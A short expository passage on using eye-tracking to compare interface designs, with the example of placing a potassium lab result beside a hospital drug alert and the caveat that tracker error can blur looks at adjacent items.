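Designers can also use gaze to compare interfaces. A hospital could move the potassium result from another page to beside the alert, then test whether more doctors look at it before overriding the alert and whether they reject more false alerts. Tracking errors matter less when the same people use the same tracker with both designs, but they don't always cancel out. When the result is beside the alert, the tracker might record a look at one as a look at the other, so the designer would have to leave more space between them in the test than in the finished display.
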